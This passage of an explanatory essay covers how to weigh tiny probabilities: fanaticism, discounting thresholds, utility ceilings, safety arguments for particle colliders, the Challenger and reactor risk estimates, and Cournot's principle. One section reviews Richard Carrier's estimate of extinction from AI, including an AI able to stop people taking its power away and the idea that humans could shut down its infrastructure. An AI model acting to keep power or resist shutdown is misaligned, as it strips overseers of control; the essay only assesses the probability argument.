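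A lower threshold makes the cycle longer. With Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, the cycle would take 2 quadrillion trades, or about 63 million years at one trade a second. Tarsney accepts that this makes exploitation difficult but still thinks cyclic preferences are a serious drawback. A defender of tail discounting might prefer the other side of the dilemma. They can give full weight to slight reductions in a substantial risk and still refuse the mugger, whose promised days of life lie at the far end of the ranking. But they must then give up the idea that a tiny change in probability can never outweigh a large and certain benefit.

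### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

In the devil's 50,000 swaps, a series of apparent improvements ended in near-certain death. Beckstead and Thomas turn the case into a trilemma, in which every theory about the value of uncertain prospects, with or without a threshold, must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

A theory is timid if, for any percentage cut in probability, however small, there is some prize and some probability of winning it for which no larger prize would more than make up for the cut. If a theory is not timid, there is some fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, for which a larger prize can always more than make up for the cut. The reasoning behind the devil's swaps then applies to any sure prize and any target probability. For example, about 27,600 cuts of 0.1% reduce a certainty to a probability below one in a trillion. A theory that is not timid must therefore be reckless,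 unless it gives up transitivity.

The proof depends on the percentage staying fixed. If the acceptable cuts shrank from 0.1% to 0.01%, then to 0.001% and so on, even an endless series of them would leave the probability above 99.8%. A theory that required the cuts to shrink in this way would be timid.

Small-probability discounting is timid at the threshold, where a slight fall in probability can make any prize worthless. Just above the threshold, it can still look fanatical. If value has no upper limit and the threshold is slightly below one in 2 quadrillion, then for any certain good outcome, a one-in-2-quadrillion chance of some finite prize is better. Kosonen points out that this seems no less objectionable than the same conclusion about a slightly smaller chance. Making the threshold vague reduces the contrast, but some near-fanatical choices remain unless the threshold is much higher,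 which would mean ignoring serious risks.

Timidity also has a less obvious drawback, involving places that nobody can affect. Suppose we can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. A distant planet has a 10% chance of having no happy lives and a 9% chance of each number from 1 to 10. By coincidence, our gamble succeeds exactly when that planet has none. The totals across both places are then as follows.

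| Total happy lives | Probability if we choose the sure life | Probability if we gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Gambling moves 1% of the probability from one life to 11. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the sure life, meaning that it gives at least as high a probability of reaching any given total, and a higher probability for some totals. If events on the distant planet should make no difference to our choice, the gamble must also be better when we consider our own planet alone. A similar argument works for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough prize. So a person who rejects fanaticism must either reject stochastic dominance or let their choice depend on places they cannot influence.

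Wilkinson thinks it is better to accept fanaticism. He adds that a person who rejects it may have to make judgments they know they would reverse if they learned more. For example, if they have suitable, independent background uncertainty about how a distant planet has fared, a long shot can dominate a sure thing, so they should choose the long shot. But once they learn how the planet has fared, they may prefer the sure thing again, whatever they learn.

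However, the principle that distant events are irrelevant is less secure than it seems. Kosonen describes an argument by Jeffrey Sanford Russell that it conflicts with stochastic dominance when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, on toss n, and each of two planets then receives 2ⁿ happy lives. In a slightly worse game, each prize is one life smaller. The full game is better for each planet, so if we can judge the planets separately, two full games are better than two of the worse ones. But the two worse games can be linked by a second coin, which decides which planet gets 1 life and which gets 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each planet still faces the same probabilities as in the worse game, but the total is always 2 × 2ⁿ, the same as with two full games, so neither pair is better. Someone could restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes,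 but they would need a reason for the restriction.

Tarsney also argues that distant facts can reasonably affect our choices. In one example, a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft. Design 1 will work if the universe is vast and contains millions of other civilisations, and Design 2 will work if the universe is small and we are probably alone. The two theories are equally likely. Tarsney finds it reasonable to prefer Design 2, because it gives intelligent life a better chance of surviving somewhere. If he is right, concern about the total outcome can justify a choice that would look arbitrary if we considered only our own planet.

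Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* gives a more general reply on behalf of those who reject fanaticism. He argues that some of the arguments against them affect only the less plausible versions of their view, and that the others raise difficulties that fanatics also face.

### A ceiling on utility

People who accept timidity do not have to ignore any probabilities, because they can put a ceiling on utility, which is the main alternative. Beckstead and Thomas regard a ceiling on value as the most natural explanation of timidity. When a prize is already near the ceiling, a far larger one is hardly better, so it does not justify even a small extra risk.

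For example, let the utility of saving N lives be

N ÷ (N + 10 billion)

This utility function rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Saving eight billion lives has a utility of about 0.44, so a one-in-a-million chance of doing so is worth about as much as saving 4,400 people for certain. A government that used it would rather fund hospitals that save 5,000 people than take that chance. No number of lives could make a one-in-a-million chance of saving them worth much more than saving 10,000 people for certain, so the mugger cannot raise the stakes beyond a fixed limit by adding victims.

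A person who follows this approach takes every probability into account and satisfies Independence, so the pump with the $10,000 ticket does not work on them. Standard sets of axioms for expected utility theory also imply that utility has a ceiling and a floor. But the theory does not determine where they should be, and choosing how quickly utility levels off can settle a decision just as choosing a threshold can. If we replace 10 billion in the formula with 10 trillion, the one-in-a-million chance is worth about 7,990 lives, and the government should remove the danger after all.

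The more serious objection is ethical. Under the original formula, saving 990 billion lives for certain is better than a 99% chance of saving any larger number, even a trillion trillion. Kosonen also describes a coin toss, from Beckstead and Thomas, in which heads creates a vast number of happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In an alternative, heads creates far more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. If the smaller number of lives already brings utility close enough to its ceiling, the extra headache outweighs all the extra lives. Similarly, with a floor on utility, the chance of giving one more person a lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of creating a vast number of additional miserable lives.

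If utility has an upper limit and depends on the value of the whole world, the past can affect which option is better. Suppose that humanity's past was probably wonderful but may have been mediocre. One option will create many happy lives if the past was wonderful, and the other will create a few if it was mediocre. Most people would choose the first, which has the higher probability and the larger benefit. But if a wonderful past has already brought utility near its limit, additional lives add little, and the second option can have higher expected utility.

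Kosonen shows that a ceiling can also conflict with the ex ante Pareto principle, under which a prospect is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for some. Someone who adds up everyone's well-being and then converts the total into utility with a ceiling will sometimes favour a prospect that is worse for somebody and better for nobody.

A ceiling on utility does not even guarantee that large, certain benefits will outweigh tiny changes in probability. Tarsney considers someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and have an excellent future. If they save a life, they most likely improve a world already near the ceiling, so they gain almost no utility. Reducing the risk of extinction helps in the case where the world would otherwise fall far below the ceiling, so they may prefer a minute reduction in that risk to saving a life.

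### Whose probability?

Anyone who uses a threshold must also choose which probability to compare with it, because the same danger can be negligible for each person and almost certain for the group. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration, which briefly excites everyone there. If 200,000 people are present and the bullet will hit one of them, each has a risk of one in 200,000. Someone who applies Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 to each individual would judge the shot better for everybody, because they would count the excitement and ignore the risk of injury. By ex ante Pareto, firing would then be right, even though somebody will almost certainly be hurt. People who ignore small probabilities therefore have to reject ex ante Pareto, as many people with a ceiling on utility must.

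The risk to each victim is only one candidate. We could also ask how probable it is that one person's action will make the difference. Kosonen's case of the asteroid defences shows what can go wrong with that answer. Suppose the asteroid would kill eight billion people, and a billion operators each control one missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If they all fire, the probability that at least one succeeds is

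1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But if every operator ignores a one-in-a-billion chance, nobody fires. Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem in principle, because with two quadrillion missiles, each having a one-in-two-quadrillion chance, the combined probability is again about 63%.

An expected value calculation avoids this result. One launch saves eight lives in expectation if nobody else fires, and about three if everyone else does, because it then matters only when every other missile misses. Either figure would justify a small sacrifice.

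The best reply for people who ignore small probabilities is to consider what the group can achieve. Together the operators have a 63% chance of success, so each should do their part. But this reply implies that an operator should not fire alone but should fire if a billion others do, even though the launch then does less expected good. Kosonen notes that what someone should do could therefore depend on the choices of people far away, even when the outcomes are independent. This makes the dependence on distant events harder to accept than in Russell's example, where a coin linked the outcomes.

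One objection is that someone who ignored very small risks would never wear a seat belt. If the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and a person makes 50,000 similar journeys, the risk on each is about one in 5 million. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have used such precautions to argue that acting on tiny probabilities need not be fanatical. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about seat belts but disputes the conclusion that one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff can justify arbitrary sacrifices. It proposes that people add up a risk over a lifetime before comparing it with a threshold. A driver would then adopt a policy of wearing a seat belt to reduce a risk of 1 in 100.

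That proposal matches ordinary practice, but it leaves open which occasions to add together. Car journeys form an obvious group. It is less clear whether to group a lifetime of meetings with muggers, or whether a government should combine the risks of asteroids and pandemics. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring improbable states always depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Dividing a risk among people or occasions creates a similar difficulty.

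These choices matter for extinction risks. Kosonen argues that small-probability discounting does not undermine longtermism, the view that the value of our most important choices depends mainly on their effects on the far future. On estimates like Toby Ord's, the risk from engineered pandemics is too large for any of the usual thresholds to exclude. One person's chance of preventing the catastrophe may be too small, but a person who does nothing for that reason is like the operator who leaves the missile on the ground. If they consider what everyone working on the problem can achieve, the probability may be well above the threshold. Kosonen does think that discounting might change which risks people should focus on, because a danger that is itself extremely improbable could still be ignored, however many people might work on it.

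### A range of permissible attitudes

Tarsney's monograph, published by Cambridge University Press, defends a position between fanaticism and its opposite, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes towards extreme risks. This position rules out full fanaticism because a fanatic can prefer a St. Petersburg-style game to every prize the game could pay, and so be exploited by the money pump with the fresh game. It also rules out the most general form of anti-fanaticism, on which some sure improvement is always preferable to a sufficiently small shift in probability, because that policy leads to cycles like the one with the 100 prizes.

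Between these limits, a person may set any ceiling on their utility function, even one so high that they act as if maximising expected value in every case they will meet. They may also have no settled preference between some long shots and a sure thing. Incomplete preferences seem to expose people to another money pump, since someone with no preference between two jobs might swap the first for the second, and then the second for a slightly worse version of the first. Tarsney answers that rationality also constrains a person's plans, so someone who gives up the better version of a job must not intend to accept the worse version later.

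A drawback of this position is that it offers less guidance. It also allows some people to give up a certain and excellent future for humanity for a tiny chance of a better one. Many people would call that choice irrational, but a person with a high enough ceiling could make it without breaking any of Tarsney's rules.

But Tarsney thinks there is less freedom in practice than this suggests. In the distant planet example, uncertainty about things we cannot affect made a gamble stochastically dominate a sure gain. Real people face a great deal of such uncertainty, for instance about how many animals have ever lived and whether their lives were good. Tarsney proves that with enough background uncertainty of the right kind, the option with the higher expected value becomes stochastically dominant. If the value of the world is the sum of the value of all the lives in it, anyone who respects stochastic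 dominance must often choose as an expected value maximiser would. Tarsney thinks this probably applies to many choices between reducing extinction risk and funding ordinary public health programmes, although the estimates involved leave room for disagreement.

The argument stops applying when the probabilities are small enough relative to the burden of acting on them. At any moment, a person with no symptoms might be carrying a new pathogen that could end humanity. If we estimate the value of the future to be high enough, maximizing expected value could require that person to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work every day, whereas Tarsney's view permits them to go out to dinner.

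## When a stated probability is smaller than the evidence supports

Most of the puzzles so far specify their probabilities. In practice, someone has to estimate the probability and may get it wrong. An error of one in a million hardly matters if the estimate is 10%, but it is a thousand times larger than an estimate of one in a billion.

### Known chances and rough credences

A ticket in a fair billion-ticket lottery has a known one-in-a-billion chance of winning. A person who gives the same probability to a mugger's promise is only stating a rough credence. They can imagine a few ways the promise might be genuine and a great many ways it might not be, but they don't believe that one mugger in every billion tells the truth.

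Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, uses this difference to defend ignoring some small probabilities. Clatterbuck thinks the usual objections to discounting are most serious for known chances, and leaves open whether anyone may round those down to zero. The case for rounding down a small credence is that the evidence is often too coarse to support such a precise number. With a ruler marked only in centimetres, you can tell that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but you can't reliably distinguish 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm. Similarly, weather forecasters may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but perhaps not 11% from 12%.

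We can't tell from what we know about muggers whether a promise of magic has a probability of 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁵. If a mugger offers 10¹⁴ happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, the offer is worth 100 days at the higher probability and a tenth of a day at the lower, so the right choice depends on which probability is correct. It also depends on rival possibilities, such as a second mugger who will make a better offer to anyone who still has a wallet. Clatterbuck, building on Monton's work, concludes that a person in this position may treat such probabilities as zero, because they know too little for the differences to guide a rational decision.

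This partly answers the objection that every threshold is arbitrary. The threshold depends on the evidence, so it should be much lower for a well-studied danger than for a mugger's claim to have magical powers. But someone who is 75% confident that a probability is high enough to change their decision must still decide whether the remaining doubt justifies ignoring that probability. Clatterbuck accepts that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

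It is also unclear why they should round to zero. If the evidence allows any probability from zero to one in 900 million, zero is only one end of the range. Clatterbuck finds this most troubling when the probability is the chance that a missile will stop an asteroid. Treating that chance as zero seems reckless, since a wasted missile costs little and an asteroid could kill everyone. Clatterbuck thinks the best reply is that people may choose a figure from the range for practical reasons, which here favour a high one.

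That reply is sensible for the missile, but it weakens the case against paying the mugger. Pascal's stakes are just as lopsided, since he could lose a wallet or miss 1,000 quadrillion happy days. He needs some further reason to keep his wallet, such as equally credible ways in which paying could do enormous harm. Clatterbuck thinks rounding down is more acceptable when several remote possibilities support different choices. It is hardest to defend when one poorly understood danger stands out and the precaution takes few resources.

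### Allowing for a flawed argument

A calculated probability usually rests on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the experts' argument is sound. If X happens, A is either true or false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

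The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X | A) for the probability of X given A, we get

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

The experts have calculated only P(X | A). Suppose their figure is one in a billion, the probability that their argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Then

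P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the experts' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more precise calculation that lowered their figure to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

The result depends heavily on the two added numbers. The table keeps the calculated figure at one in a billion and varies the others.

| Probability that the argument is flawed | Risk of catastrophe if it is | Overall probability |
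|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 million |

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Many papers with serious errors are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. A heavily checked safety report should have a lower error rate, but the rate would have to be vastly lower to justify ignoring the possibility of error in a one-in-a-billion estimate.

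Some errors are in the arithmetic, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Others are in the model. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The underlying theory can also be incomplete. When Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, nobody knew that radioactive decay heated it, so rechecking his arithmetic would not have corrected the estimate.

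The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A mistake in a safety proof doesn't make the activity dangerous. We could go on dropping pencils even if a published proof that this cannot destroy the world were faulty. Ord and colleagues say that where there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one as dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. We therefore can't use the formula to decide how worried to be until someone has examined the proposed mechanism.

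An obvious objection is that an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. This is right for a figure near 50%, but a one-in-a-billion figure has almost no room to fall. The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. If there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and we should take experts' figures at face value, the example gives

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

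This is still a hundred times the original figure.

Adding a second argument for safety can help much more than improving the first. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice, arguments about the same danger often share assumptions, so the improvement is usually smaller.

### Particle colliders

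In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks, which could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Busza and colleagues explained in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a dangerous strangelet would have to be reasonably stable even when very small, and negatively charged so that it attracted nuclei. Physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt that such objects exist or that RHIC could make them.

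In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz tried to put an upper limit on the risk without relying on a theory of the collisions. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years. If their collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would have ended up in stars and destroyed them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this they calculated an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability of catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years.

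The argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The risk from a possible flaw would then exceed the stated bound unless the chance of catastrophe, if the argument were flawed, was below about one in 150,000.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how physicists had interpreted the bounds. Dar and colleagues had said that their bound, 2 × 10⁻⁸ per decade, showed it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But that is 50 million decades, and 50 million times 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 1, so the bound is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the Busza review said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed such reassurances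 after Kent criticised them, and said they stood by their theoretical arguments.

An upper bound is a ceiling on the risk, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent proposes asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were equal to the bound. For a world of six billion people, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But anyone who rejects that calculation needs another way to decide how small the bound must be, and the physicists hadn't offered one.

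Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument from survival. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, they explain that observers always find that their own planet has survived, even in a universe where most planets are destroyed. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* later found a "fundamental error" in their correction. It added that, on conservative assumptions, the earlier work supported a value of only a tenth for one factor in their calculation, where they had used a thousandth.

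The debate moved on to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, and the fear that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's first safety report, in 2003, relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate at once. The 2008 report relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays instead, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes. That report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), estimated that cosmic rays had already caused collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, and about 10³¹ across the visible universe.

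The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates usually flies off at high speed, while the collider's products could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The safety case therefore has several layers. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays, with no visible effect. If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ellis and colleagues concluded that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger".

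Ord and colleagues praise this layered approach but don't think it settles the matter. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of a population of 6.5 billion. Even if the safety case has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They doubt that anyone should assume a figure that low without an argument. Physicists can reply that the layers provide that argument, because danger would require several independent surprises. This is a good reason to use a figure well below 0.15%, although the layers share some physics and might fail together.

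Careful checking does not justify trusting every number, however small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the 2008 report on the LHC's safety, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No amount of checking could make the chance of a mistake nearly that low. The LHC has since run for years without harming the Earth, but this hardly helps us tell a risk that small from a one-in-a-million risk, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived either.

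### The Space Shuttle and the Reactor Safety Study

Other small official probabilities have been tested against a more informative record. On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven, because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them. According to Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), NASA's management told the investigating commission that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that the engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100.

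The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two crews, about one for every 68 launches. Both estimates come from the investigation of the first loss, so the 110 flights that followed are a fairer test. One of these, *Columbia* in 2003, ended in disaster. The probability of exactly one loss in 110 flights is about 37% if the risk is 1 in 100, and about 0.11% if it is 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is more than 300 to 1 in favour of the engineers' estimate, even though NASA had redesigned the boosters before those flights.

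The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did better. Its team, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, traced the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimated that a reactor's core had about a one in 20,000 chance of melting each year. In 1978 a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

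One accident does not refute the estimate. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, so a risk of one in 20,000 gives about a 22% chance of at least one meltdown. Worldwide, the total is around 20,000 reactor-years, in which we would expect one accident at the same rate. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the last involved three reactors. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The study also examined only American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. The estimate seems to have been too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five, while NASA's target was more than a thousand times lower than the actual rate of losses.

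The study also estimated that, across 100 American reactors, an accident would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years. We can't check this figure against the record in the same way, because fifty years without such an accident is what we would expect even if the true rate were a thousand times higher.

### Is 1% a reasonable minimum?

People who distrust tiny probabilities sometimes assign at least 1% to any unprecedented catastrophe. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a post from From the New World, rejects this intuition, pointing out that probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 40 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a trillion. This shows that tiny probabilities can be reasonable, but we can calculate this one only because we know how coins behave. We have no comparable model of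 an unprecedented catastrophe, so we can't tell whether its probability is close to 0, close to 1 or somewhere between.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives a reason why a 1% credence can matter so much. Suppose we are 99% confident in a model on which the future contains 10¹² lives, and 1% confident in one on which it contains 10³⁰. The expected number of lives is about 10²⁸, almost entirely because of the model we think is probably wrong. Chappell concludes that critics can't show that the stakes are low just by showing that low stakes are likely.

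He was responding to David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the "time of perils" hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will soon fall and stay very low, allowing humanity to have an enormous future. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad objects that Chappell and others give such claims a substantial probability without offering much new evidence for them. He calls this "the nontrivial probability gambit".

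One of Thorstad's objections is that anyone can invent more high-stakes stories. He gives the example of a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. If being conceivable were enough to justify a probability of 1%, this future would have to get 1% too. But at most 100 incompatible futures can have a probability of 1% each, so nearly all the futures we could describe must have less.

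Thorstad also points out that the time of perils hypothesis combines several claims. In the versions that give the future the most value, the risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stays low for a million years or more. If someone gave each of three such claims a 10% probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, the probability of all three would be 1 in 1,000. Similarly, relying on a 1% credence at each of six separate steps in an argument divides the expected value of the conclusion by a trillion.

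Chappell replied that his numbers were meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that he finds the time of perils far more credible than the carols. He also denied that his side must supply all the evidence. Reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and Chappell thinks some of Thorstad's own assumptions are extreme, such as near-certainty that humanity won't colonise other star systems in the next two thousand years.

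Thorstad is right that ignorance doesn't justify a probability of 1%. His argument about incompatible futures shows that most of them must be improbable, but it can't show that a particular one is. Ignorance also doesn't justify the probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that he would be willing to give the time of carols. We can give a tiny probability to one order of a shuffled pack of cards because we can count the possible orders and have reason to think them equally likely, but nobody has counted the possible futures in this way.

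A post on the forum LessWrong, *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, argues that evidence may not settle such disagreements. Measurements of an asteroid's orbit lead everyone towards the same estimate, even if no similar asteroid has ever hit the Earth. But if two accounts of an unprecedented danger predict the same events up to the present, those events have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they can't change anyone's mind. A critic replied that people can learn a lot about a new danger from its parts. For example, aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could use physics to predict what a Moon-sized one would do to their planet. That works if the rival accounts disagree about some of the parts, because people can then look for evidence about those parts.

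A probability stated without evidence can also be too high. Kent writes that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or oceans had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The actual analysis contained no such figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large".

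People can be cautious without inflating a probability. Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. On this view, someone who thinks the probability is one in a million has reason to act and doesn't need to claim that it is 1%.

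### An estimate below 10⁻²⁰

The historian Richard Carrier made the opposite error from the people who insist on 1%. In an interview posted on LessWrong as *All existential risks are of such vastly low probability*, he considered two ways in which badly designed AI might cause human extinction. The first was an AI that turned out to have more power than its makers intended. Carrier thought this was probably inevitable and might well cause deaths, but he put the probability that it would lead to extinction below 10⁻²⁰. The second was an AI powerful enough to stop people from taking its power away. He thought such an AI would have a 33% to 67% chance of causing extinction, but he also put the probability that one would ever arise below 10⁻²⁰.

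His reason was that AI depends on power stations, servers and networks that people control and could shut down or bomb. An AI that tried to build its own would need a long time, and people would notice and stop it. This is a serious argument that the danger is small. But suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is wrong and that an AI of the more powerful kind will arise. With Carrier's lower figure of 33%, the probability of extinction is then about 3 × 10⁻⁷, more than 10 trillion times higher than his estimate allows.

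To justify a probability of 10⁻²⁰, Carrier would have to expect about one error in 100 billion billion judgments of this kind. The argument also concerns technology that didn't yet exist and how people would respond to it, which are harder to predict than the collisions physicists studied at RHIC.

One reader of the interview suggested that Carrier's definitions might explain part of the result. Carrier had described the less powerful kind of AI as one that people would overcome, and if that is true by definition, such an AI can hardly cause extinction. But the risk then depends on which kind of AI people will build. Carrier's other figure below 10⁻²⁰ was his answer to that question, and no definition supports it.

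## Whether evidence can refute a claim of small probability

Carrier's argument was too weak to support a probability below 10⁻²⁰, but the figure could still be right. Checking it would require evidence about the world, and it is not obvious that any evidence can contradict a probability. A prediction that an asteroid will hit the Earth this year is wrong if none does, but neither a safe year nor an impact would contradict the claim that the chance is one in a million.

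This was a serious problem for the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict them. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper 1959) considers the claim that a coin lands heads half the time. We would eventually give up this claim if the coin landed heads on every toss, but a fair coin can produce a run of heads of any finite length. A run of a hundred has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and we should expect one in a long enough series of tosses. Even many such runs would not contradict the claim, because together they make up one longer improbable sequence, and only an infinite record could contradict it.

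People could therefore use chance to explain anything. Popper imagines someone who says that particles move at random and just happen, for now, to move as the law of gravity requires. The probability of such a coincidence is tiny but above zero, so it is almost certain to happen if the universe lasts long enough. Popper thought such explanations had no scientific value because they would fit any regularity.

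In practice, physicists often reject claims about probabilities. Popper concluded that they do so by deciding to rule out some very improbable events. He proposed the rule that nobody should attribute an effect to chance if people can reproduce it at will. For example, the molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly crowd into one part of it by chance. If a physicist could make this happen again and again, the estimate of its probability must be wrong. The rule works well for gases, but it can't test claims about the probability of human extinction because nobody can repeat extinction.

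Popper also noted that claims with no deadline are especially hard to refute. "Every head is followed immediately by a tail" fails as soon as two heads come up in a row, but "every head is followed by a tail sooner or later" is consistent with any finite run of heads. Similarly, no amount of waiting can refute the claim that a catastrophe will happen eventually.

### Cournot's principle

Mathematicians had been ruling out improbable events long before Popper. Cournot's principle holds that an event with a very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. It is named after Augustin Cournot, who discussed it in an 1843 treatise. Shafer (2006) recounts Cournot's example in *From Cournot’s Principle to Market Efficiency*: a heavy cone balanced on its point, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. Cournot held that we learn something about the world from probability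 theory only because it rules out such events.

To test whether a coin is fair, for example, we first choose a result that would be very improbable if it were, such as at least 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, which has a probability of less than one in a billion. By Cournot's principle, this will not happen with a fair coin, so if it does happen, we conclude that the coin is not fair.

We have to choose the result in advance because every exact sequence of 1,000 tosses is far more improbable than this, and one of them must occur. Andrey Kolmogorov included a version of the principle in the 1933 book that gave probability theory its modern axioms. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov’s Grundbegriffe*, finds the requirement to choose in advance implicit there. Kolmogorov also warned against combining too many conclusions of this kind. In a lottery with a million tickets, we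 can be practically certain that any particular ticket will lose, but we can't conclude that they all will.

The mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who named the principle in 1949, distinguished a strong form from a weak one. In the strong form, the improbable event will not happen on a particular trial. In the weak form, it will happen only rarely over many trials. The weak form is easier to believe, and the British logician John Venn thought it a common mistake to suppose that very unlikely things never happen. But we can't use the weak form to draw a conclusion from a single record, which might be one of the rare exceptions. Shafer argues that anyone who estimates a probability from an observed frequency relies on the strong form.

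Cournot's principle is a rule for neglecting small probabilities. Borel, who set thresholds between one in a million and one in 10⁵⁰, called it "the only law of chance". Like small-probability discounting, it faces the problem of where to set the threshold, but it guides belief rather than action. A person can therefore reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair after seeing a result that a fair coin would produce one time in a billion, and still refuse to ignore a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction.

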